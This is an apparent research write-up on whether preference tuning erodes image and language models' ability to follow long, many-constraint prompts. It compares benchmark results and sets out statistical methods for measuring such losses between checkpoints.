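Short and long scores are not directly comparable because the long prompts test a different mix of points. FLUX.1-dev scores 61.0 on the short prompts and 69.4 on the long ones, but it may not follow long prompts better. Long prompts have more test points about attributes, and the extra description may make other points easier. Its logical reasoning score rises from 29.8 to 54.4, perhaps because the long version describes a picture that the model has to infer from the short version. Readers can still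 compare how each score changes when developers tune the model.

### FLUX.1-dev before and after tuning

The first tuning method, DanceGRPO, is an existing way of applying GRPO to image generators. The second, SLAS, is Sun and colleagues' own. It is meant to stop trivial differences in reward from steering the training, the problem that the Pref-GRPO work called an illusory advantage. SLAS computes an image's advantage as

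$$A = \operatorname{sign}(\Delta r)\,|\Delta r|^{1+\gamma},$$

where $\Delta r$ is the image's reward minus the average for its group and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. If $\gamma$ is 1, an image that is ten times as far above the average gets a hundred times the advantage. SLAS also divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, not of one prompt's images, so a group with nearly equal rewards has little influence.

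Both methods used the prompts from HPD v2 and the same reward, a weighted sum of the CLIP score and HPS-v2.1, a preference score.

| Starting model | Tuning | Short prompts | Change | Long prompts | Change | Long score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | None | 61.08 | – | 69.22 | – | – |
| FLUX.1-dev | DanceGRPO | 60.64 | −0.44 | 65.72 | −3.50 | Fell |
| FLUX.1-dev | SLAS | 62.60 | +1.52 | 68.32 | −0.90 | Fell slightly |

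Wang and colleagues scored the untuned model separately and got 60.97 and 69.42, within about 0.2 points of these figures. DanceGRPO's loss on long prompts is far larger than that difference and meets the definition of erosion above. The loss with SLAS is small enough that it might not appear in a second training run.

DanceGRPO also made FLUX.1-dev worse on the very short prompts in GenEval, lowering its score from 0.66 to 0.54. Even on prompts for a single object, the success rate fell from 98% to 88%, so the model's problem is broader than missing the details of a long prompt.

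The damage also varies with the training setup. In the Pref-GRPO experiments, tuning the same model on a mix of HPSv2 and CLIP scores slightly raised its GenEval score. Sun and colleagues also found that DanceGRPO improved a much smaller model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 0.42 to 0.51.

The SLAS version is therefore the cleaner test of whether length matters. Its GenEval score was 0.67, so the tuning had not broadly damaged the model, but it still did slightly worse on long prompts while improving on short ones. However, the evidence from this version that length matters is a drop of only 0.9 points on long prompts.

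### What the tuned models lost

The category scores show where the points went. Each figure is the change from the untuned model:

| Category | DanceGRPO, short | DanceGRPO, long | SLAS, short | SLAS, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | −9.9 | −11.1 | −3.9 | −6.8 |
| World knowledge | −2.4 | −2.2 | −5.7 | −2.0 |
| Attributes | +1.4 | −3.0 | +4.1 | −1.0 |
| Actions | 0.0 | 0.0 | +8.5 | +2.1 |
| Relationships | +0.6 | −1.2 | +3.2 | +0.8 |
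| Logical reasoning | +10.1 | +2.0 | +13.5 | +6.1 |
| Grammar | −4.0 | −6.8 | −6.6 | −6.4 |
| Combined concepts | +10.4 | +0.5 | +9.9 | +2.3 |
| Layout | −0.2 | −1.5 | +2.6 | +1.0 |
| Text in the image | −9.5 | −11.7 | −9.5 | −5.2 |

Category scores are much noisier than the overall score. The two teams' figures for the untuned model differ by 7.3 points for logical reasoning on long prompts and by about 5 for text in the image. After tuning, the attributes score rises on short prompts and falls on long ones, which fits the suspicion, but the change is too small to rely on.

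The larger changes suggest a different explanation. With DanceGRPO, scores for style, grammar and text in the image fell by almost as much on short prompts as on long ones. On short prompts, gains of about ten points each in logical reasoning and combined concepts offset most of those losses, but on long prompts these gains nearly disappeared.

One likely reason is that the untuned model had less room to improve on long prompts. It scored 47.3 for combined concepts on short prompts and 67.1 on long ones, so a detailed prompt already raised its score more than tuning did. Much of the difference between short and long prompts may therefore come from the lack of a gain on long prompts rather than from the model dropping details it used to include.

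The loss in style does look like a failure to follow instructions. Sun and colleagues describe DanceGRPO's images as over-stylized, with exaggerated contrast. A model that gives every picture the same look will fail when someone asks for a different look, whether the prompt is short or long.

### Long prompts without any tuning

UniGenBench++ checks at most ten points per prompt. *DETAILMASTER* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a real specification. Its 4,116 prompts average 285 tokens, or roughly 200 words, and each has about 18 requirements. The researchers started from detailed captions of real photographs and had models add details about the objects, people, positions, lighting and relationships in each scene.

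These are the percentages of requirements that four of the stronger models met:

| Model | Object attributes | Person attributes | Positions | Relationships | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 51.5 | 34.9 | 41.6 | 47.5 | 95.8 |
| Qwen-Image | 51.0 | 39.3 | 47.0 | 60.0 | 98.4 |
| GPT Image-1 | 59.4 | 40.4 | 53.9 | 63.1 | 97.5 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 57.5 | 35.9 | 46.5 | 62.4 | 98.8 |

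The models nearly always got the background right but missed around half of the other details. These rates depend on the judge model. When Jiao and colleagues replaced their judge with a more lenient one, FLUX.1-dev's score for relationships rose from 47.5% to 74.4%, though the ranking of the models stayed much the same.

Most of the missing attributes belonged to objects that were absent from the image or that the checking models could not recognize. FLUX.1-dev showed 51% of all requested object attributes, but 89% of those belonging to objects that the checking models found.

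Jiao and colleagues also sorted the prompts into five groups by length, from under 250 tokens to over 400. For every model they plotted, accuracy on attributes, positions and relationships fell as prompts got longer. Attributes became less accurate even for the objects and people that appeared. Longer prompts also describe busier scenes, so the comparison can't separate the effect of length from the effect of having more to draw.

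The test also covers only finished models, so it doesn't show whether tuning made any of them worse.

### Short and long captions in training

Sun and colleagues suggest that their scores on long prompts fell because HPD v2 contains mostly short prompts, but they did not test this. Caption experiments make the explanation plausible. These experiments train models on images paired with descriptions rather than on preferences, but researchers can vary the length of the text while keeping the images the same.

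Jiao and colleagues tested SD-XL, an older image generator that accepts only 77 tokens. They added a T5 text encoder alongside its original CLIP encoders and trained only the part connecting T5 to the frozen generator, using two million images. They trained some versions on detailed captions and others on the same captions cut to 30 tokens or fewer, and also varied how much of a prompt the model could process. The first three columns of scores below come from their own long prompts, and the last from T2I-CompBench, where prompts average 13 tokens.

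| Training captions | Token limit | Object attributes | Relationships | Style | Colors, short prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original SD-XL) | 77 | 24.4 | 9.8 | 68.9 | 57.1 |
| Short | 77 | 24.4 | 8.4 | 46.6 | 57.0 |
| Short | 512 | 25.4 | 10.1 | 66.2 | 58.6 |
| Long | 77 | 27.4 | 10.7 | 53.7 | 60.6 |
| Long | 512 | 30.5 | 13.1 | 70.0 | 61.1 |

With the limit at 77 tokens, training on short captions lowered six of the eight long-prompt scores, most of them slightly. The one large drop, in style, also occurred with long captions, so caption length can't be the whole cause.

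The researchers conclude that training on long captions matters more than accepting long prompts, but the evidence is thin. The model trained on long captions with a 77-token limit beat the one trained on short captions with a 512-token limit on six of eight measures, but often by less than a point. Combining long captions with the higher limit clearly worked best.

In *i1*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) found a much stronger effect in models they trained from scratch. They gave each image in a large public collection a one-sentence caption and a one-paragraph caption, then trained six models on different mixes of the two. They tested the models on GenEval's short prompts in three forms: as written, rewritten as a paragraph by a language model, and repeated several times.

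| Share of long captions | As written | Rewritten | Repeated 4 times | Repeated 12 times | Repeated 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| 20% | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| 100% | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.46 |

The repeated prompts are the most revealing because repetition makes a prompt longer without adding requirements. The model trained only on short captions lost about half its score when the prompt appeared 20 times. So an image model can do badly on a long prompt simply because the prompt is longer than the captions the model was trained on.

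The reverse also happened with the model trained only on long captions, which scored just 0.17 on the original prompts but 0.49 when the same words appeared 12 times. It could draw what the prompts described but handled very short prompts badly.

Making 20% of the training captions long prevented most of the harm. The score stayed at or above 0.47 at every length, and the model did no worse on the original prompts. If reward tuning works the same way, adding a small share of long prompts to a mostly short set could protect a model. This is quite uncertain, because these models learned everything from the captions, while reward tuning adjusts a model that has already learned to handle long text.

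Unlike Zeng and colleagues, Jiao and colleagues found that training on long captions also improved results on short prompts. This is probably because Jiao and colleagues froze the original SD-XL, which had already been trained on short captions, whereas Zeng and colleagues' last model had not been trained on any.

Developers can also get around the problem when people use the model, by having a language model expand short prompts. Zeng and colleagues did this with a model trained only on long captions and got the best scores in their table. GenEval still checks only the original prompts' requirements, so a score of 0.73 doesn't measure how many of the added details appeared in the images.

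### The variety of the tuning prompts

The closest evidence on the prompts used in tuning comes from *Lens*, a Microsoft paper by Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) that describes an image generator with 3.8 billion parameters. They argue that reinforcement learning should cover the same range of subjects as the earlier training, or the model may get worse at whatever is missing.

Their set has 8,406 prompts on subjects from food to interface design. Each prompt specifies one to four kinds of detail, such as color, number or position. GPT-4.1 wrote ten criteria for each prompt, and a smaller model scored the images on these criteria and on whether the picture made physical sense. This scoring method resembles the rubric rewards that helped language models with long specifications.

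To test whether variety matters, the researchers tuned the same starting model on smaller sets for the same number of steps. The GenEval score was 0.930 with the full set, 0.920 with half of it and 0.916 with a quarter. These differences are small, and training on the smaller sets also repeated each prompt more often, so the drop may not come from reduced variety.

Removing the tuning prompts that asked for text in the image had a clearer effect. The model scored 0.832 on a test of rendering text without them and 0.869 with them. *Lens* doesn't give the score from before tuning alongside these, so tuning without those prompts could have made the model worse at rendering text or just improved it less. Still, a lack of such prompts could help explain why FLUX.1-dev got worse at text in Sun and colleagues' experiment.

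These results concern the prompts' subject matter, not their length. A direct test of length would be to tune one copy of a model on short prompts and another on long versions of the same prompts, with the same reward, and then score both copies on both forms. Neither Sun and colleagues nor the Microsoft team did this. Liu and colleagues' reward tuning used long captions and improved prompt matching at every length, but it also used a different generator and reward, so comparing it with the FLUX.1-dev losses can't isolate the effect of prompt length.

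### Prompt details that fade inside the network

Network design may cause some of the trouble with detailed prompts. In many recent generators, including FLUX.1-dev, each layer updates the representations of the prompt and the image together. Training scores only the image, so it doesn't directly reward the network for preserving the prompt's details from layer to layer.

*Prompt Reinjection* (2026) reports that those details do become harder to recover deeper in the network. The researchers trained a small classifier at each layer of three image generators to tell whether a word in the prompt was a noun, an adjective, a number, a spatial term or something else. Accuracy fell steadily with depth in all three, most sharply for spatial terms. The fading that Xiang measured in language models is different because it happens as more text follows the prompt.

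When a classifier fails at a deep layer, the generator may still have the information, because it may already have passed into the representation of the image. A second experiment gives some evidence that information is actually lost. When the researchers added the prompt's early representation back into later layers, without retraining, GenEval scores rose by 6.5% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 5.6% for FLUX.1-dev.

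Fading might help explain why positions were among the hardest requirements for Jiao and colleagues' models. The researchers offer another possible reason, that models tend to put things in the center of the picture or where those things usually appear in photographs, whatever the prompt says.

But fading alone can't explain why FLUX.1-dev's score on long prompts fell from 69.2 to 65.7 after tuning, because the untuned model already had the problem. Tuning would have to make the fading worse. The probes don't show whether it does, because they covered only models as released and used GenEval's short prompts. The remedy is also mainly evidence about short prompts, since it raised scores on requests for one or two objects, where length was not the difficulty.

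## How to measure the loss in a given model

Anyone who has the checkpoints from just before and just after preference tuning can test whether the tuning made a model worse at following long requests:

1. Run both checkpoints with the same chat template, system prompt and sampling settings.
2. Write each request in a version with few constraints and a version with many, keeping the task and the types of constraint the same.
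3. Score every constraint separately. Also have a judge model compare the whole answers, side by side if possible, because it can overlook missing content when it grades answers alone.
4. Sample several answers to each request from each checkpoint.
5. Compare per-constraint rates first, then all-constraint rates, then the individual requests that went from pass to fail.
6. If there is a loss, repeat the tuning with long requests in place of short ones, to find out whether the short requests caused it.

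Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 are good subjects because their developers published a checkpoint after each stage. But a single checkpoint can be unrepresentative. *Signal and Noise* (2025) reports that scores vary from one checkpoint to the next within a training run, and that averaging scores over neighboring checkpoints makes comparisons between models more reliable. Developers who saved several checkpoints near the end of each stage can average their scores in the same way.

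### Matching the short and long requests

The easiest way to match the long and short versions of a task is to build the short ones from the long one. If a task has 20 constraints, the long version includes all of them and ten short versions include two each. Every constraint then appears once in a short request and once in the long one, so a difference between the short and long rates can't come from one version having harder constraints.

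Drawing constraints at random for each version is riskier. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on requests with one to twelve constraints from a pool of 36 types. About 98% of the possible twelve-constraint combinations contained incompatible constraints, so the long requests over-represented types that combine easily. The average difficulty of the constraints was still about the same at every length, but it might not be in a smaller test.

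The types matter because adding constraints lowers the success rate more for some than for others. In Vasileva's results, each added constraint lowered the success rate on structural constraints, such as an exact number of paragraphs, twice as much as on wording constraints, relative to each type's original rate. Overall, the per-constraint success rate fell from about 72% with one constraint to 41% with eight.

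Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexIF*, found no such decline in requests with one to three constraints; the per-constraint rate stayed between 33% and 40%. Their test covers a much narrower range of constraint counts. They also kept only tasks that a strong model could complete in at least one of eight tries, so the requests with more constraints may contain easier ones.

Filtering out impossible requests is sensible, but neither of the two checkpoints should do the filtering. Suppose the earlier checkpoint completes each of 300 requests half the time, and the testers keep the 150 it completes on its first try. If they ran the same checkpoint again, it would complete only about 75 of those, an apparent fall from 100% to 50% with no change in the model.

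A third version, with two constraints and enough background text to match the long version's length, would separate the effect of the number of constraints from that of prompt length. Xu and colleagues found that conversations of four to ten turns made no difference to how often models met a constraint. But length alone hurt image models trained only on short captions, so the third version is worth including.

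### Programs, judges and checklists

A program is the best scorer for any constraint it can check, because it applies the same rule every time. But it can count a change in style as a failure to follow instructions. One IFBench checker fails any answer with an asterisk outside a bullet marker, so bold text alone causes a failure. If preference tuning taught a model to use more bold text, its score on that checker would fall even if it handled the bullets as well as before. Xu and colleagues left this constraint out of their test, and Vasileva removed bold, italics and headings from answers before checking them.

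Judge models can check tone, audience and content, but their individual verdicts are noisy. Xu and colleagues had three judges grade the same answers from 14 models. The choice of judge changed the share of a model's answers that were graded as meeting every constraint by 5 to 9 percentage points, though all three judges ranked the models almost identically. Even the two judges with the highest agreement differed on about one constraint in 18, so they would differ on roughly one constraint in an answer with twenty.

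Using one judge for both checkpoints removes most of the difference in strictness, but not the noise in the judge's verdicts. If a judge wrongly fails 2% of the constraints that an answer meets, a perfect answer to a twenty-constraint request has a 67% chance of a perfect score ($0.98^{20}$). A judge biased toward the tuned model's style could also hide a loss, so people should check a sample of the verdicts on each checkpoint's answers.

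A dependency-aware checklist keeps a judge from giving credit for details of an object that isn't in the image. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to turn each image prompt into yes-or-no questions and record which questions depend on others. For "two green apples on a blue plate", whether the apples are green depends on whether there are any apples. If the judge answers that there are none, every question that depends on that answer also gets a no, without the judge looking at the image again, so a green pear can't earn credit for green apples.

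The benchmark's 310 prompts average about 430 words and 30 questions each. The best of 11 closed image models met 85.5% of the requirements and the worst met 52.3%, although nearly all of them scored above 90% on an older test with shorter prompts. The two most accurate judge models agreed with a human annotator on 93.0% and 91.9% of 1,810 questions about another set of images. When a second language model wrote the questions, every system's score fell by 5 to 9 points, but no system moved more than one place in the ranking. A fair comparison therefore uses the same questions for both checkpoints.

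Some constraints in a written request depend on others. Suppose a user asks for three recommendations, none of which may involve hiring. An answer with no recommendations doesn't propose any hiring, so a simple checklist would give it credit for that constraint. Such a checklist would give many undeserved points to models that write less after tuning.

The drawback is that one omission can count many times. If a model leaves out an object that ten other questions depend on, the score counts eleven misses. It helps to report a second score for only the details whose object or section is present, as Jiao and colleagues did for image models.

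### How a uniform loss looks like a problem with long requests

Suppose preference tuning lowers the per-constraint rate from 95% to 94%, equally on short and long requests, and the model misses each constraint independently of the others. With $n$ constraints, the all-constraint rate is then the per-constraint rate raised to the power $n$:

| Constraints per request | All met, before | All met, after | Fall in points |
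|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.3% | 88.4% | 1.9 |
| 5 | 77.4% | 73.4% | 4.0 |
| 20 | 35.8% | 29.0% | 6.8 |
| 60 | 4.6% | 2.4% | 2.2 |

The model became slightly worse at every constraint, since the per-constraint rate fell by one point on both short and long requests. A tester who compared only the first and third rows might wrongly conclude that the model had become worse at handling length, because those rows show a small loss on short requests and a large one on long requests. If the per-constraint rate had stayed at 95% on short requests and fallen to 94% on long ones, the loss would be specific to long requests.

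The same arithmetic can hide a loss when requests have very few or very many constraints. With two constraints per request, the all-constraint rate falls by 1.9 points, which is easy to dismiss as noise. Many popular tests have no more than three constraints per request. With sixty, hardly any answer meets every constraint before or after tuning, so the rate has little room to fall. At these per-constraint rates, the fall is largest at about 18 constraints.

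### When misses come together

Real misses are not fully independent, so the per-constraint rate alone doesn't determine the all-constraint rate. A model that answers 100 requests with twenty constraints each and misses 100 constraints in total has a per-constraint rate of 95%. Its all-constraint rate is 95% if five answers miss every constraint and the rest miss none, but 0% if every answer misses exactly one.

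Tuning could therefore lower the all-constraint rate by spreading the same number of missed constraints over more answers. People who need every constraint met would then be worse off. If the all-constraint rate falls while the per-constraint rate stays level, the misses have probably spread in this way.

Xu and colleagues found that every model completed more multi-constraint tasks than it would if it met or failed each constraint independently. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 59.3% of tasks with one constraint, so under independence it would pass 20.9% of tasks with three ($0.593^3$), but it passed 31.6%. They attribute the difference to some tasks making all of their constraints hard to meet.

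Vasileva measured how often pairs of constraints fail together and found an average correlation of only 0.067, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always fail together. The highest correlations, about 0.5, were between constraints that depend on the same feature of the answer. For example, an answer with the wrong number of sentences fails both a requirement for an exact number of sentences and one for an acrostic spelled out by their first letters. Similarly, a model that learned to write longer answers could break a word limit, a sentence limit and a paragraph limit at once, and a test with all three would count one change in behavior as three losses.

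Even a weak correlation matters when a request has many constraints. If every pair in a twenty-constraint request had a correlation of 0.067, the rate of meeting all twenty would be 52% before tuning and 46% after under the beta-binomial, a standard model of correlated outcomes, compared with 36% and 29% with no correlation. The fall is still about six and a half points, against less than two for requests with two constraints, so a uniform loss would still look worse on long requests.

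Testers should calculate these figures separately for each model. Across Vasileva's 15 models, the per-constraint rate with eight constraints was 40.7% and the all-constraint rate was 5.7%. If misses were independent, the all-constraint rate would be less than 0.1%. Much of that gap could come from pooling strong and weak models. If one model meets 90% of constraints and another meets 30%, and each misses them independently, together they average 60% per constraint and 21.5% for all eight. A single model with a 60% per-constraint rate and independent misses would meet all eight 1.7% of the time.

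### Requests that newly fail

Suppose both checkpoints answer the same 300 long requests, and the number of passes falls from 108 to 87, or from 36% to 29%. The average doesn't show what happened to individual requests:

| | Pass after tuning | Fail after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Pass before tuning | 63 | 45 |
| Fail before tuning | 24 | 168 |

The net fall is 21 requests, or 7 points, but 45 requests (15% of the total) went from passing to failing. If another 21 requests had started to pass, the average would not have changed, even though the same 45 would still have failed. Reading those 45 answers can show what went wrong, for example that the model now skips constraints in the middle of a prompt.

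McNemar's test shows whether the fall is larger than chance would explain. It uses only the requests whose result changed. If tuning had no effect, a change in either direction would be equally likely, so about half of the 69 changes should be new failures. With $b$ requests going from pass to fail and $c$ from fail to pass, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(45-24)^2}{45+24} \approx 6.4.$$

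A value at least this large would occur by chance about 1% of the time ($p \approx 0.01$). An ordinary comparison of 36% with 29%, which ignores that both checkpoints answered the same requests, gives a $p$ of about 0.07. The test treats the requests as independent, so ten variants of one task should not count as ten requests.

Some of the 45 new failures would have happened without tuning, because a model can complete a request in one sample and fail it in the next. If a checkpoint completes a request 70% of the time, this happens in 21% of sample pairs ($0.7 \times 0.3$).

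To estimate how many changes are of this kind, testers can run the same checkpoint twice. Suppose that between two runs of the earlier checkpoint, about 20 requests go from pass to fail and 20 go from fail to pass. Subtracting these leaves 25 new failures and 4 new passes that resampling doesn't account for. By this estimate, tuning caused new failures on about 8% of the requests, not 15%, although the net fall is still 21 requests. The correction is rough, partly because the tuned checkpoint may be more or less consistent between runs than the earlier one.

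Testers learn more by sampling ten answers per request from each checkpoint, because they can then see whether a request's pass rate fell from 90% to 80% or from 90% to 10%. A single failure can be weak evidence. In *FollowBench* (2023), when GPT-4 failed a version of a request, it also failed every version with more constraints only 42% of the time.

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) separates the noise that comes from sampling answers from the noise that comes from the choice of questions. For $N$ requests and $K$ answers to each from both checkpoints, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

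$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_a^2/K}{N}}.$$

Here $\sigma_q$ measures how much the true difference varies between requests, and $\sigma_a$ measures how much the observed difference varies between answers to the same request. Wang found that $\sigma_a$ was usually larger across many tests. If $\sigma_a$ is twice $\sigma_q$, going from one answer per request to eight cuts the standard error by 45%. More answers per request then help little, so it's better to add requests.

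On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, two models' scores must typically differ by 11 points before an ordinary comparison can tell the models apart. Comparing them question by question lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated samples lowers it to between 2 and 4.

### Forgetting, item by item

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) counts gains and losses on individual questions for almost 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning. Its measure of forgetting, $F$, is the share of questions that a model answered correctly before a stage of training and incorrectly after it. A matching measure gives the share that went from incorrect to correct.

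Some of those changes come from guessing, so they estimate how many and subtract them. With $k$ options per question, and accuracies of $a_{\text{pre}}$ before training and $a_{\text{post}}$ after it, the correction is

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}}), \qquad F_{\text{true}} = \max(F - F_{\text{chance}},\, 0).$$

The fraction estimates how many correct answers were lucky guesses. With four options, a guess is wrong three times as often as it is right, so a model that got 20% of questions wrong before training probably guessed about 6.7% correctly. If its accuracy after training is 70%, about 30% of those lucky answers become wrong, or 2% of all questions. Subtracting that 2% lowers a raw forgetting figure of 15% to 13%.

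The table shows some of their results after this correction, as percentages of all questions:

| Before and after | Forgotten | Gained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base to Instruct | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, base to Instruct | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base to Instruct | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B base to QwQ 32B (reasoning) | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| QwQ 32B to INTELLECT-2 (further reasoning training) | 1.3 | 1.4 |

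Llama's gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so its average hardly changed even though it lost more than a tenth of the questions. The balance varied by subject. Llama gained 19.3% and lost 7.3% in mathematics, but gained 3.9% and lost 25.3% on culture questions. Across the study, larger models generally forgot less, and merging a trained model with its earlier version did not reliably prevent forgetting.

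These figures don't isolate preference tuning, because the Instruct models had been through several stages of training. They correct for guessing, but not for answers that change simply because a model is sampled again. Few of INTELLECT-2's answers changed, and Harmon and colleagues think its training changed it very little, which suggests that resampling had a small effect on strong models. Weaker models may be less consistent.

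Some of the apparent forgetting was a failure to follow the test's instructions. Some models trained on code answered with a number when the prompt asked for a letter, or put the answer inside a Python program. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models keep learning, cites similar evidence that part of measured forgetting is a recoverable loss of alignment with the task, not a loss of knowledge. For constraints, a simple check is to repeat the newly failed requests with a reminder to meet every requirement. If most then pass, the model can still meet the requirements but has become less likely to do so without the reminder.

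A model can meet a constraint by chance. For example, most answers avoid the word "perfect" whether or not the request bans it. An evaluator can measure how often this happens by giving the model the same task without the constraint and checking how many answers meet it anyway.

Hou and colleagues also argue that researchers should measure forgetting over all of post-training, not after a single stage. That makes sense for a developer deciding what to release, since the small loss on IFEval after Olmo 3's DPO stage disappeared during RLVR. But only comparing the model before and after the DPO stage can show what preference tuning did.

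### The control that settles the cause

If the test finds a loss, the tuning stage caused it, but the short requests in that stage may not be the reason. The tuning may instead have rewarded a certain style or trained the model for too long. To find out, developers can tune one copy of the earlier checkpoint on short requests and another on long versions of the same tasks, using the same tuning method, number of pairs, answer-writing models and judge for both. The length cap must be high enough that the software doesn't cut off the long requests.

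If only the copy tuned on short requests gets worse at long ones, short requests are the likely cause. If both copies get equally worse, something other than request length is the cause. Each version needs several training runs, because even runs on the same data can give different results. A third copy, tuned on pairs with randomly assigned labels, would show how much of the change comes from further training of any kind.

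Tuning on long prompts may not prevent a loss if the preference judgments ignore the details. Ban and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on about 10,000 real user prompts, half of which had 17 or more requirements, and changed only the reward between runs. When the reward was HPSv3, a preference score for the whole image, the model's checklist score on new prompts fell by about 14%, while its HPSv3 score rose by 33%. When the reward was the checklist, the checklist score rose by 8%.

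The drop was much smaller in their experiment with FLUX.1-dev, where tuning on PickScore, another preference score, lowered the checklist score by 1.1%. Tuning on the checklist raised that score by 6.8%, and tuning on both rewards raised it by 10.5%. The combination also improved the PickScore result, so following the prompt more closely doesn't have to make images less attractive.

A more complete control would therefore use four copies of the model, one for each combination of request length (short or long) and scoring method (one judgment of the whole output or a separate score for each constraint). If long requests help only when each constraint is scored separately, the problem lies in the scoring as much as in the length of the requests.

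### Whether other models inherit the loss

Developers often train new models on the outputs or judgments of existing ones, so a loss in one model could spread, most obviously through its outputs. If the share of constraints a model follows falls from 95% to 94% and misses are independent, the share of its twenty-constraint answers that miss at least one rises from 64% to 71%. SFT on those answers would train a new model on more examples of ignored constraints.

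The evidence on this is indirect. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, SFT on GPT-4o-mini's answers lowered the Multi-IF scores of all four models. The models may have inherited GPT-4o-mini's weaknesses, but SFT on another model's answers can also cause forgetting. Hou and colleagues report that training a model on its own outputs tends to cause less forgetting.

Learning from pairs of answers seems less likely to pass on a weakness directly. Tülu 3 got better at following constraints when the chosen answers came from a model that was worse at following them. Olmo 3 got worse at following constraints when the chosen answers came from a model that was better at it.

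The evidence that models inherit weaknesses through judgments is stronger, at least for images. Su and colleagues showed that preference training can weaken a reward model's ability to check an image against its description. HPSv3 is weak at this, and Ban and colleagues' generator followed prompts less closely after they tuned it on HPSv3. These results suggest that a weakness can pass from a judge to the model it trains, though neither experiment traced a single loss from start to finish. Tülu 3's preference data also included GPT-4o's flawed judgments of constraints, but that doesn't show that preference tuning caused GPT-4o's mistakes.

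Developers could have each of the two checkpoints from the original test answer the same long requests, train one copy of a new model on each set of answers, and compare the copies. They could then repeat the experiment with the checkpoints judging a fixed set of answers instead of writing them. Any consistent difference between the copies would come from what preference tuning had changed in the checkpoint used to train them.

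## What missed constraints mean for delegated work

In delegated work, a person gives a model a whole job and uses the result without watching each step, so they may never notice that the model missed one of twenty instructions. Current models miss at least one fairly often, though many of the misses are harmless.

### How often models meet every requirement

ComplexIF, published in November 2026, tests models on conversations in which the user adds constraints at different turns, and scores only the final answer. In the part that programs check, the best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every constraint on 48.4% of tasks. The average was 25.1%.

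None of those tasks had more than three constraints. On average, the models met every constraint on 33.4% of tasks with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. Xu and colleagues found that most models, strong or weak, succeeded about a third as often with three constraints as with one. Only the two Gemini models did better, succeeding about half as often.

These constraints are unusually fussy, such as putting a keyword at an exact position in the text. The average also understates what the models can do, because eight of the nine open models ran without written-out reasoning. Turning reasoning on raised Qwen3.5 27B's score from 22.3% to 37.6% but used about eight times as many tokens.

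The other part of the test is closer to an ordinary brief. Each task has up to 20 requirements, such as tone, persona and scope, and judge models check most of them. The models met 90.6% of the individual requirements. They met every requirement on 75.7% of tasks with one to three requirements, but on only 28.3% of tasks with 15 to 20, even though Claude Opus 4.6 had completed each of these longest tasks at least once while the researchers were building the test. Opus had the highest score on this part, 76.5%, but it wrote the tasks and was one of the three judges, so its lead may not mean much.

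In conversations of four to ten turns, models met constraints from the first turn as often as those stated just before the final answer, so forgetting doesn't seem to explain the misses. Longer jobs may be different. Xu and colleagues cite another benchmark, SEQUOR, in which accuracy fell over 50-turn conversations.

Models also miss instructions about code. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou et al., 2026) added five rules to each of about 2,200 programming tasks and tested 31 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus. A typical rule limits lines to 79 characters or sets a format for documentation. The best model followed all five rules on 46.75% of everyday programming tasks and 40.95% of contest problems. *SWE-IF* left out most of the rules that Gemini 2.5 Flash already followed over 90% of the time, so models probably do better with ordinary style guides.

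The rules also made the code less likely to work. On the everyday tasks, the share of programs that passed their functional tests fell by an average of 5.8% when all five rules came in one prompt. It fell by 9.3% when the model wrote the program first and then revised it for one rule at a time, although the models followed more of the rules that way. Splitting the work into steps helped with comma bans and JSON formats, but each extra edit to a program can break code that worked.

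Models also followed rules in the middle of the list less reliably than those at the beginning or end, which is a reason not to put an important instruction in the middle of a brief.

In *SWE-IF*, people's ratings of models for coding matched a combination of correctness and rule following better than they matched either one alone. Preference data from human comparisons of code may therefore reward constraint following to some extent, but the link could also exist because generally better models do well on everything.

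These scores can't show whether preference tuning caused any of the misses, because neither test includes a checkpoint from before the tuning. The tests also leave out GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, and anything newer. The latest models may well do better.

### What a miss costs

A per-constraint rate counts every miss equally, but the person who gave the instructions rarely would. Suppose a company asks a model to write an email to its customers and send it. The brief has twenty constraints, including these five:

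| Constraint | How someone could spot a miss | Can they repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it under 150 words | A program counts the words | Yes, before sending |
| Use a friendly tone | A person reads the email | Yes, before sending |
| Take prices from the current list | Someone compares the email with the list | Yes, before sending |
| Leave out customers who have opted out | Someone compares two lists of addresses | Not after sending |
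| Do not send it until a manager approves | The email has already gone | No |

An email that breaks only the word limit and one that breaks only the last rule both score 95%. Someone can fix the first with a minute of editing, but any other mistakes in the second are permanent because nobody had a chance to correct them.

The chance that a mistake gets through depends on both the model and the check on its work. Suppose the company delegates 1,000 jobs with twenty constraints each. If the model meets 99% of the constraints, it misses about 200 of them, compared with about 400 if it meets 98%.

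| Per-constraint rate | Jobs with a miss | Jobs with an undetected miss, if checks catch 90% of misses | Jobs with an undetected miss, if checks catch 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 18% | 2% | 8% |
| 98% | 33% | 4% | 15% |

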